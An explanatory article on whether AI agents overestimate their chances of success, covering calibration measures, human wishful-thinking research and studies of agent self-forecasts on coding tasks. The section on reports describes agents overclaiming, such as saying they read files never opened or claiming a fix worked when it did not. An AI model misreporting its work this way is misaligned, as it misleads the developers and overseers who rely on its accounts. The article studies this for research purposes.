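# Do AI agents overestimate their own success?

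## What is an optimistic self-forecast, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. People who give a long task to an agent want to know how likely it is to succeed, and one easy way to estimate this is to ask the agent. A self-forecast is an agent's stated probability that it, or another agent built on the same model, will complete the task. Self-forecasts are optimistic when they are higher, on average, than the actual success rate.

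*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a software engineer wants an error in a login service repaired. Before any code is written, an agent estimates a 72% chance of success, reasoning that the issue is clear and the fix follows patterns already in the codebase. Partway through the repair, a monitoring agent estimates 78%. A reviewing agent then reads the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), calls it "a correct and complete fix" and estimates 92%. An agent told to look for faults still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. All four figures count as self-forecasts because, in the study, the agents that assessed the work ran on the same model as the agent that did it.

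A single failure is weak evidence of optimism, because a well-calibrated forecaster who says 92% should still be wrong about one time in twelve, and this could have been one of those times. To show optimism, we have to compare a series of forecasts with their outcomes.

### Forecasts, grades and reports

A forecast is one of three things the engineer could have asked for, and each can be too favourable in a different way.

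A forecast gives the probability of an outcome that the agent doesn't yet know, and it can be made before or after the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, stated before an attempt, from after-the-fact confidence, stated once an answer exists. The 92% above is after-the-fact confidence, but it is still a forecast because the test results were not yet known. In-advance confidence can be hard to obtain because a model that reasons at length before replying may solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and only then estimate its chances. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step tasks.

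A grade rates work that already exists. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and then rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. Such a scale doesn't define how often a patch rated 8 should pass its tests, so we can't measure overestimation by subtracting a success rate from the grade. Researchers instead use two comparisons to show that grades are too high. The first compares a judge model's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs. It is used to study self-preference bias, the tendency of a model to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The second keeps the work fixed and changes only how the conversation presents it. A model shows self-attribution bias if it gives the same patch a better grade when the patch appears as its own earlier turn. The second comparison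 is cleaner because it holds the quality of the work constant. In the first, as Khullar and colleagues point out, a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better.

A report is an agent's account of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked their final messages against the log of their actions. An agent overclaims when its report contradicts the log, for example by saying it read a file it never opened. This definition can be applied without guessing the agent's intent, whatever the quality of its work.

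*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real use. A developer complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist when the program needed them, but the developer restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after this, and found that it discarded every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the effect was false. The paper studies a somewhat wider class than overclaiming, since it also counts claims that the record merely fails to support. It also notes that an agent can accurately describe a task it left unfinished, or misdescribe one it completed.

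So evidence about one of the three doesn't apply to the others without further argument. An agent that predicts a 30% chance of success and succeeds three times in ten is a good forecaster, but it may still falsely claim to have run tests.

### Overconfidence and desirability bias

Here, overconfidence is the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. Desirability bias is judging an outcome more likely because you want it. Forecasts and outcomes are enough to calculate overconfidence, but this difference alone can't show that desirability bias caused it.

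*External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) offers two explanations for a gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency, neither of which involves wishful thinking. The forecaster may know little about how common the event is. Yates's example is a layperson forecasting defaults on personal loans who, unlike a banker, doesn't know the usual rate. Or the forecaster may have a response bias, such as a habit of giving high numbers.

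Overconfidence can arise without wishful thinking, as it does in image classifiers, which have no stake in what the pictures show. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a deep image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced part of the problem to training. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

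Desirability bias can also occur without overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster would have put the chance of an outcome at 20% but says 30% out of hope, and the true rate turns out to be 30%. The forecast is biased even though it matches the true rate. Detecting the bias requires an experiment that changes how much the forecaster wants the outcome while keeping the evidence the same. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is to give or withhold a goal while keeping the task the same.

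### Four measures

Take N tasks. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent states for task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then:

Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Overconfidence can be positive or negative and is usually reported in percentage points. Its weakness is that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For example, an agent has zero overconfidence if it forecasts 90% on tasks it completes 70% of the time and 10% on an equal number of tasks it completes 30% of the time.

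Expected calibration error (ECE) closes that loophole. Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies; in the example that Guo and colleagues give, 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. To compute ECE, one sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the distance between average forecast and success rate within each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. With nₖ forecasts in bin k:

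ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |success rate in bin k − average forecast in bin k|

ECE uses absolute values so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel, but this means ECE alone can't distinguish an overconfident agent from an underconfident one. ECE also depends on how the forecasts are divided into bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while other researchers put an equal number of forecasts in each bin, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little.

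The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The aim was a rule that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. A line of algebra shows why it works. If the true chance of success is q and the agent states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice today's figure.)

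The term q(1 − q) comes from the tasks, so a forecaster can't remove it by being honest or skilled. Raw Brier scores can therefore mislead when used to compare agents with different success rates. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's, so forecasting those rates for every patient would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475. The second diagnostician did better than this baseline, while the first did worse despite having the better raw score.

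The last measure ignores the level of the forecasts and looks only at their order. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, and AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures it. The name comes from the graph on which the measure began, but Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a plainer reading, worked out for radiologists rating scans. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For agents, pair every success with every failure. A pair earns 1 if the success had the higher forecast, ½ if the two forecasts were equal and 0 otherwise:

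AUROC = total points ÷ (number of successes × number of failures)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it works on grades from 0 to 10 as well as on probabilities.

### Two agents and ten tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same three. Agent A's forecast is an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B's forecast is 90% on the three tasks where it succeeds and 70% on the seven where it fails.

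| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 80% | 76% |
| Success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Overconfidence | +50 points | +46 points |
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Brier score | 0.46 | 0.346 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

A's Brier score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.46, and B's is (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.346. Pairing each success with each failure gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. A's forecasts tie in every pair, and each tie is worth half a point, while B orders every pair correctly.

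The two agents are almost equally overconfident, and B's ECE is slightly worse. Yet B's forecasts contain all the information the engineer needs. After seeing a few of B's results, the engineer can learn that 90% means the work will succeed and 70% means it needs checking. Subtracting 0.7 from each forecast and multiplying by 5 turns the 90% forecasts into 100% and the 70% forecasts into 0%, which reduces the Brier score to zero. Even the crudest correction, subtracting 46 percentage points from every forecast, gives forecasts of 44% and 24% and a Brier score of 0.134.

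A's forecasts can't be repaired this way, because any formula applied to a constant returns a constant. The best constant is 30%, which brings overconfidence and ECE to zero but leaves a Brier score of 0.21, the same 0.3 × 0.7 that comes from the tasks. (Brier's own example had rain on three occasions out of ten, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42 on the doubled scale.) A is now perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts still don't help the engineer identify the seven patches to distrust.

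Correcting B's forecasts this way assumes that, on new tasks, B will still give 90% to the ones it completes and 70% to the ones it fails. Ten tasks are weak evidence for that, though if B had assigned its three 90% forecasts at random, the chance of their matching the three successes exactly would have been 1 in 120.

Real rescaling methods work on the same principle. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe, fits two numbers to past outcomes, one that stretches the scale and one that shifts it. As long as the stretch is positive, the forecasts keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change. Kaddour and colleagues found a real case close to agent A. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of one model's patch reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, but their AUROC was 0.58. Whether training can improve the order as well as the level is a separate question.

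### From P(IK) to P(IS)

Asking a language model about its own chances of success goes back to work on question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability it gives, before any answer is proposed, that it will answer a question correctly.

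To train P(IK), the researchers had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label from the question. On new trivia questions, the largest model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Results on other kinds of task were mixed, with an AUROC of only 0.606 on story completion. On arithmetic the AUROC was 0.928 but the Brier score was a mediocre 0.194, because the model, like agent B, ranked the questions well but gave them the wrong probabilities. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. The errors on unfamiliar tasks were mostly underconfident, so a model's self-assessment need not be too optimistic.

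A model's P(IK) might reflect only which questions are hard for everyone, and no self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge.

Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea from answers to whole tasks. P(IS), "probability that I succeed", is the probability that an agent built on model M completes task t, given the information I available when someone asks:

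P(IS) = P(an agent built on M succeeds on t | I)

The estimate depends on the information available, I. Before the work, I consists of the task description and read-only access to the code. The assessing agent may not run anything at this stage, because it might anchor on a half-built solution. During the work, I includes the steps so far, and afterwards it includes the patch. The correct estimate can therefore change as the work proceeds. A rise from 72% to 92% is a mistake if most patches rated 92% fail, but not in itself.

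A forecast made midway through an attempt predicts whether the whole attempt will succeed, and an agent may take a correct step in an attempt that is bound to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) makes this distinction and shows that AUROC can overstate the quality of such forecasts. When steps from many attempts are pooled, a forecast can score well because some tasks are easy or because long attempts tend to fail. In three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, and not its stated confidence, reached AUROCs between 0.787 and 0.855. A stricter test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step, so a forecast can score better only by predicting how the particular attempt will end.

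## Do people overestimate the chance of outcomes they want?

In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but a voter's reasons for liking a candidate may also be reasons to think the candidate will win, and some voters back whoever seems to be ahead. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, use such examples to explain why a link between hopes and forecasts doesn't prove that one causes the other. Their review of desirability bias includes only experiments in which the researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome.

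The review also leaves out forecasts of outcomes that people can influence. A runner who badly wants to win a race may train harder, so a higher forecast could be correct. Forecasts of one's own work are harder to interpret for the same reason.

### Fixed odds and a changing prize

The standard experiment uses cards. Marks (1951) showed children pairs of packs. Both packs in a pair had the same share of picture cards, which ranged from 10% to 90% across pairs. Drawing a picture card earned the child a point with one pack and lost them a point with the other. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture card. The children knew the odds, so a child who went by the odds alone had no reason to answer differently for the two packs. But when 10% of the cards were picture cards, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would earn them a point, and none did if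 it would lose them a point.

Irwin (1953) repeated the task with undergraduates and found a smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them. Only the points at stake differed, so the 13-point gap is the effect of wanting the card on their answers.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples, totaling 841 adults, who had predicted outcomes in games of chance. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they wanted to avoid it. This is roughly the ratio if 60% of people predict a card when they want it and 40% predict it when they want to avoid it. The ratio was 2.09 in studies where researchers paid for accuracy or stressed it, and 2.31 in the others, though there were too few studies to rule out a real difference.

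People tended to predict the card they wanted, but they didn't rate it as more likely when researchers asked how likely it was. In nine samples that asked this question, the prize had no average effect on the ratings. The standardised difference (the gap between two averages, divided by the spread of the answers) was 0.01, where 0.2 counts as small.

One explanation, which Windschitl and colleagues (2010) call biased guessing in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions*, is that people often judge the odds realistically and lean towards the outcome they want only when they have to guess. A person who knows that half the cards are marked can answer 50% when asked for a probability. When asked for a yes or a no, the same person has no good reason to prefer either answer, so a wish can break the tie. Consistent with this, the effect on predictions was largest for packs in which half the cards were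 marked, with an odds ratio of 4.26 against 2.55 for packs with one marked card in ten, although the differences between packs weren't statistically significant.

An agent's self-forecast is a stated probability, so the null result is the closer comparison. But a draw from a pack of cards is unusually easy to forecast because people can see the right probability, whereas nobody can look up the odds that a software repair will work.

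### Stated probabilities when the odds are unclear

*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995), the best-known sceptical paper, reports seven experiments on stated probabilities. In the first four, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would earn them money than when it would cost them money. In two of the four, their estimates were slightly lower when the colour would earn them money.

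The next two experiments used short stories about two contestants, such as firms competing for a contract. Making one contestant more attractive, for instance by asking readers to imagine they held the firm's stock, didn't raise its judged chance of winning. Readers gave a contestant a slightly higher chance when they were promised a ticket for a $75 lottery if it won. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by at least 20 points in a week. Some would get a lottery ticket if it did and others if it didn't, but both groups gave similar estimates. The experimenters had also promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested that this may have suppressed a bias. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that people can express optimistic thoughts without evaluating the evidence any differently.

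In other experiments, wanting an outcome did change the probability people gave it. Price (2000) divided people into two arbitrary teams for a darts game and asked how likely each contestant was to land closer to the bull's-eye. People rated their own team's players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. Klein (1999) had people forecast a contest between two competitors at estimating numbers of dots, and offered the forecasters $15 if a particular competitor won. The prize affected forecasts only among people who had first learned that the competitor they were judging had won the opening round. This suggests that wanting an outcome affects people's forecasts only when they also have some ambiguous evidence to interpret.

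Krizan and Windschitl found in an experiment that wanting an outcome can also lower a forecast. They paired people with a teammate for a trivia contest and paid them more if the teammate won. People were too optimistic about the teammate's chances on easy topics, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about what the teammate knew, forgetting that the opponent would find the same topics easy or hard. The two errors cancelled out, so the experiment showed no overall bias.

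Krizan and Windschitl pooled the five experiments outside games of chance that reported enough detail and found a standardised difference of 0.20. This effect is small, and the results varied widely between experiments.

### Football fans over a season

A laboratory prize of a few dollars may not make people want an outcome very much. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, used a setting known for wishful thinking. They promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next game, but they too concluded that the bias was hard to find. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, instead studied people who already cared who won. They asked fans of American football to predict each week's games through the 17-week 2008 season and paid them for accuracy.

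The 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, but those teams won half of their games. For other teams, the fans predicted wins about 50% of the time. Experience didn't remove the bias. It declined early in the season but then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

Over the season, the correlation between predicted and actual winners rose for games involving the fans' favourite team. The fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they still overestimated its success. They got no better at predicting the margin of victory.

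Experimenters can't randomly assign people a favourite team, so Massey and colleagues used statistical controls to look for the effect of desire. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after the researchers controlled for bookmakers' expectations, team quality and the fan's familiarity with the team. Fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they cared more about winning, but they rated how much they cared after making their predictions, so the predictions may have influenced the ratings.

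The bias was largest in close games. When bookmakers gave a team about a 50% chance of winning, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time. These were yes-or-no predictions, so the fans didn't necessarily believe their team had a 70% chance. Biased guessing could therefore explain much of the result, as it could with the cards.

Another possible explanation is that fans predict wins they don't expect, out of loyalty. To test this, Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, promised some fans $5 and others $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Even with $50 at stake, fans of a team were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win. Optimism was also strong among fans whose answers to follow-up questions suggested that they believed their predictions.

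Fans' numerical forecasts can be too high as well. *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion*, in Pacific Standard, describes a study by the psychologists Bradley Love, Łukasz Kopeć and Olivia Guest in which fans' forecasts for their favourite teams added up to more than 300 wins in a season. With 32 teams playing 16 games each, the total can't exceed 256. The fans as a group were therefore too optimistic, but the total doesn't show whether desire was the cause.

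### Comparing oneself with the average

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Weinstein (1980) found that people rated themselves as less likely than others to suffer misfortunes and more likely to experience good events. Many of them may have been wrong, because not everyone can have better chances than average.

Most people can have a below-average risk. Suppose 5 people in 100 have a 60% risk of a disease and the other 95 have a 1% risk. The average risk is 3.95%, so 95 people can truthfully say that theirs is below average. If those 95 answered −1 and the other five answered +3 on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the group's average would be −0.8. Researchers could report this as optimism even though nobody had made a mistake.

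A second statistical problem is that people who are unsure of a probability tend to give answers closer to the middle of the scale than the true value, so they overestimate the chance of unlikely successes even when they aren't hoping for them. Massey and colleagues guarded against this by comparing fans' predictions about their favourite teams with their predictions about other teams.

Even when people really do overestimate their chances, desire may not be the cause. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may think about their own circumstances and neglect everyone else's, or may believe that they have more control than others do. McKenna (1993) found that people thought they were less likely than others to have a car accident when driving, but not when riding as a passenger. People presumably want to avoid both kinds of accident, so desire alone doesn't explain the difference.

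### The planning fallacy

Forecasts of when a task will be done can each be checked against when it was actually done, which avoids the problem of comparing people with an average. The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students to predict when they would finish real work they were doing.

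| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Average stated certainty | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | – | 29.7% |
| Academic projects planned for the next week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Other projects planned for the next week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| School projects planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 83.5% | 43.6% |

In the last three rows, overconfidence is 37, 27 and 40 percentage points. The average delays are probably too low, since they leave out projects still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking.

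The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Fewer than half finished by that date. Their forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted longer times generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days.

Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work and how it would go, 3% about possible problems and 7% about past experience. But students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time, so the recordings alone don't show that ignoring the past caused the error in their predictions.

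An experiment gave better evidence. It involved 123 students who had up to one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students in the first group received no special instructions, and on average they predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students in the second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work, which was about a day before. They were still almost as optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. Students in the third group recalled the same thing, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual habits and described a plausible way this could happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of the first group.

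But the third group's forecasts weren't more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the first group, because students now guessed too long as well as too short. The exercise corrected the average forecast but didn't clearly improve the students' ability to tell fast jobs from slow ones.

People can be too pessimistic when they predict how long someone else will take. In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues matched each observer with a student who had done the tutorial and asked the observer to predict when that student would finish. Observers made more use of past experience than the students did, and they overestimated how long the work would take.

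Actors and observers might differ for at least two reasons. Observers know less about the actor's plans, so they have less to go on when imagining how the work will unfold. They also have less motive to explain away the actor's failures. When students explained why they had once finished a project late, they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. Comparing actors with observers changes both information and motive, so the comparison alone can't separate their effects.

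Some evidence suggests that desire contributes to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people do this partly because they enjoy expecting a task to be easy. Drawing on earlier experiments, it finds that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse, because it shortens their forecasts more than it shortens the work.

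*Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* (Taylor and Gollwitzer, 1995) found that people who had just planned how to carry out a project they had chosen had a more positive view of themselves and their prospects than people who had just weighed up an undecided choice. This fits the idea that planning encourages optimism, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wanting an outcome, because the two groups were thinking about different things.

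### Debaters who draw a side at random

Student debating tournaments randomly assign people a goal outside the laboratory. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, where competitors learn which side they must argue only shortly before the debate. The study covered 19 topics.

After 15 minutes of preparation, and before anyone had spoken, each debater estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the probability that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. This estimate excluded their own debate, so it didn't depend on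 how well they expected to perform.

Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy with a lottery ticket whose chance of winning was 1 minus the Brier score of the answer, so honest answers gave debaters the best chance of winning. Before they knew their roles, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After preparation, their answers differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and about 6 points on which side would win in other debates. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments narrowed the first gap to about 5 points and widened the second to about 8. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on either gap. Before the debate, the side debaters were assigned also had no clear effect on how they divided a donation between charities.

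More experienced and successful debaters persuaded themselves less about the facts, but were just as biased about their side's chances.

This is stronger evidence than the football study that a goal can change stated probabilities, because the goals were assigned at random. But the goal was to argue for a position, and a debater who has to defend free movement doesn't necessarily want any particular survey result to be true. The effect was also modest. If both sides moved equally, each side's estimates of the facts were about 3.5 points away from a neutral person's. Overconfidence about finishing a project on time was 27 to 40 points. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but a shift of a few points can't explain most of an error that large.

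### How a wish could change a forecast

People who want an outcome may look mainly for reasons to expect it. Schwardmann and colleagues found signs of this among the debaters, who came up with more arguments for their own side and seem not to have allowed for the imbalance when judging the facts. Selective search can't easily explain the results of the card experiments, where people knew the odds and had nothing to look for. This may be one reason prizes changed people's guesses about the cards but not the probabilities they gave.

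Wanting an outcome could also affect how people treat evidence they already have. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez (1992), people tested themselves for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who believed the result was bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. Lower standards for welcome evidence would explain why one early win raised forecasts in the dot contest, and why students dismissed their own past delays as exceptions. They could also explain how football fans learned without becoming less biased, since fans can find many results in a season to justify their next hopeful prediction.

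The planning fallacy can occur without either of these. A plan describes the steps that lead to success and usually leaves out illness, broken equipment and other work, so anyone who forecasts from the plan will be too optimistic, whether or not they care about the result. This explains why observers, who don't know the plan in detail, don't share the error, and why the error shrank when students had to imagine finishing at their usual time. It explains little about forecasts for cards or football, where the forecaster has no plan to carry out.

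Some researchers think that people persuade themselves because it helps them persuade others. In the tournaments, judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side. This theory would explain why people persuade themselves, but they would still have to do it through something like selective search. It also doesn't explain the students' forecasts well, because Buehler and colleagues found the same optimism whether or not they had told students that the study would check their accuracy. The students were therefore probably not just trying to impress the researchers.

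Wanting something can also make people more pessimistic, as when they brace themselves for disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study in which students who were short of money rated their chance of receiving an extra university bill higher than better-off students did. Five of the nine mechanisms they list could lower a forecast. So if an experiment finds no average effect, desire may not matter, or two opposing effects may have cancelled out, as in the trivia contest. To tell which, researchers have to measure what people attend to while forming a forecast as well as the forecast itself.

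## How far do AI agents overestimate their chance of success?

Every language model that Barkan and colleagues tested on short coding tasks overestimated how many it would solve. Their first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public set of programming exercises with automatic tests. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in a single attempt, and separately had it write the code. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

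The prompt asking for a forecast warned the models that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but it didn't mention overconfidence.

More capable models weren't reliably better forecasters. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their scores on other tests. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Several Llama and GPT models did this better than most of the Claude models, but only the Claude models got better at it as capability rose.

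### Forecasts from an agent at work

Writing a single Python function gives a model little to learn from as it works. To study longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an agent fixes by editing a codebase. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to fix the issue with its remaining calls, and they asked again after it submitted its work. They told the agent that they would judge it on the accuracy of its forecasts, not on whether it fixed the issue.

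The experiment covered ten models, counting a model run at two reasoning settings as two. Five were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning) and five were Claude models, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. All ten were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

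The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the first few steps because they quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to complete. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the tasks they would fail slowly caught up. For most of the OpenAI models, AUROC rose as they worked. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after the work than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others on either overconfidence or AUROC.

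### Forecasts from a second copy of the model

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and a different forecaster. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. Separate copies of each model forecast whether its attempts would succeed, once before the work, three times during it and once afterwards.

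| Average forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

After attempting the tasks, the agents overestimated their chance of success by 34 to 55 percentage points. With a sample of 100 tasks, chance would rarely move a success rate of 35% by more than about 9 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. The forecasts were also worse than saying 50% every time, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The agents' scores were between 0.33 and 0.77 before the work and between 0.36 and 0.65 after it.

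The sample is too small to show much about how well the agents distinguished their successes from their failures. Before the work, AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75, and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.78. After the work, it was 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67), respectively. Gemini 3 Pro was close to chance both times, at 0.53 and 0.51. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another.

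All three models did slightly worse after seeing the patch than before any code existed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the setting's exact internal name. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. This explanation is reasonable, but none of the three differences is statistically significant. Even if seeing the patch had no effect, three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction about one time in four.

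Even when the three models agreed, their forecasts were usually wrong. Before they started work, their forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The drop did little to predict failure, since average confidence in successful and failed attempts differed by no more than 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). By the last check, its average forecast was 10 points below its true success rate, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at telling successes from failures. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. It did get better at telling them apart, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

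### Does confidence rise or fall during the work?

The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while confidence in Claude Opus 4.5's attempts fell sharply. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the two studies asked different forecasters at different times.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that was reading another agent's record. They told that copy to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for "signs of confusion". A reader with those instructions may well find more reasons for doubt than an agent carrying out its own plan.

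The timing of the forecasts could matter just as much. Barkan and colleagues measured progress in tool calls, and when an agent finished early, they carried its last forecast forward to the remaining steps. Their averages for the later steps therefore include many forecasts that agents made as they submitted their work. Kaddour and colleagues made their last mid-run check with a quarter of the attempt still to go. If we add their forecasts for finished patches, confidence falls during the run and then recovers, rising from 17% to 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 47% to 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Part of this recovery may have occurred because the final reviewer saw a tidy patch instead of a record of false starts.

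The models and tasks differ too. Neither study varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

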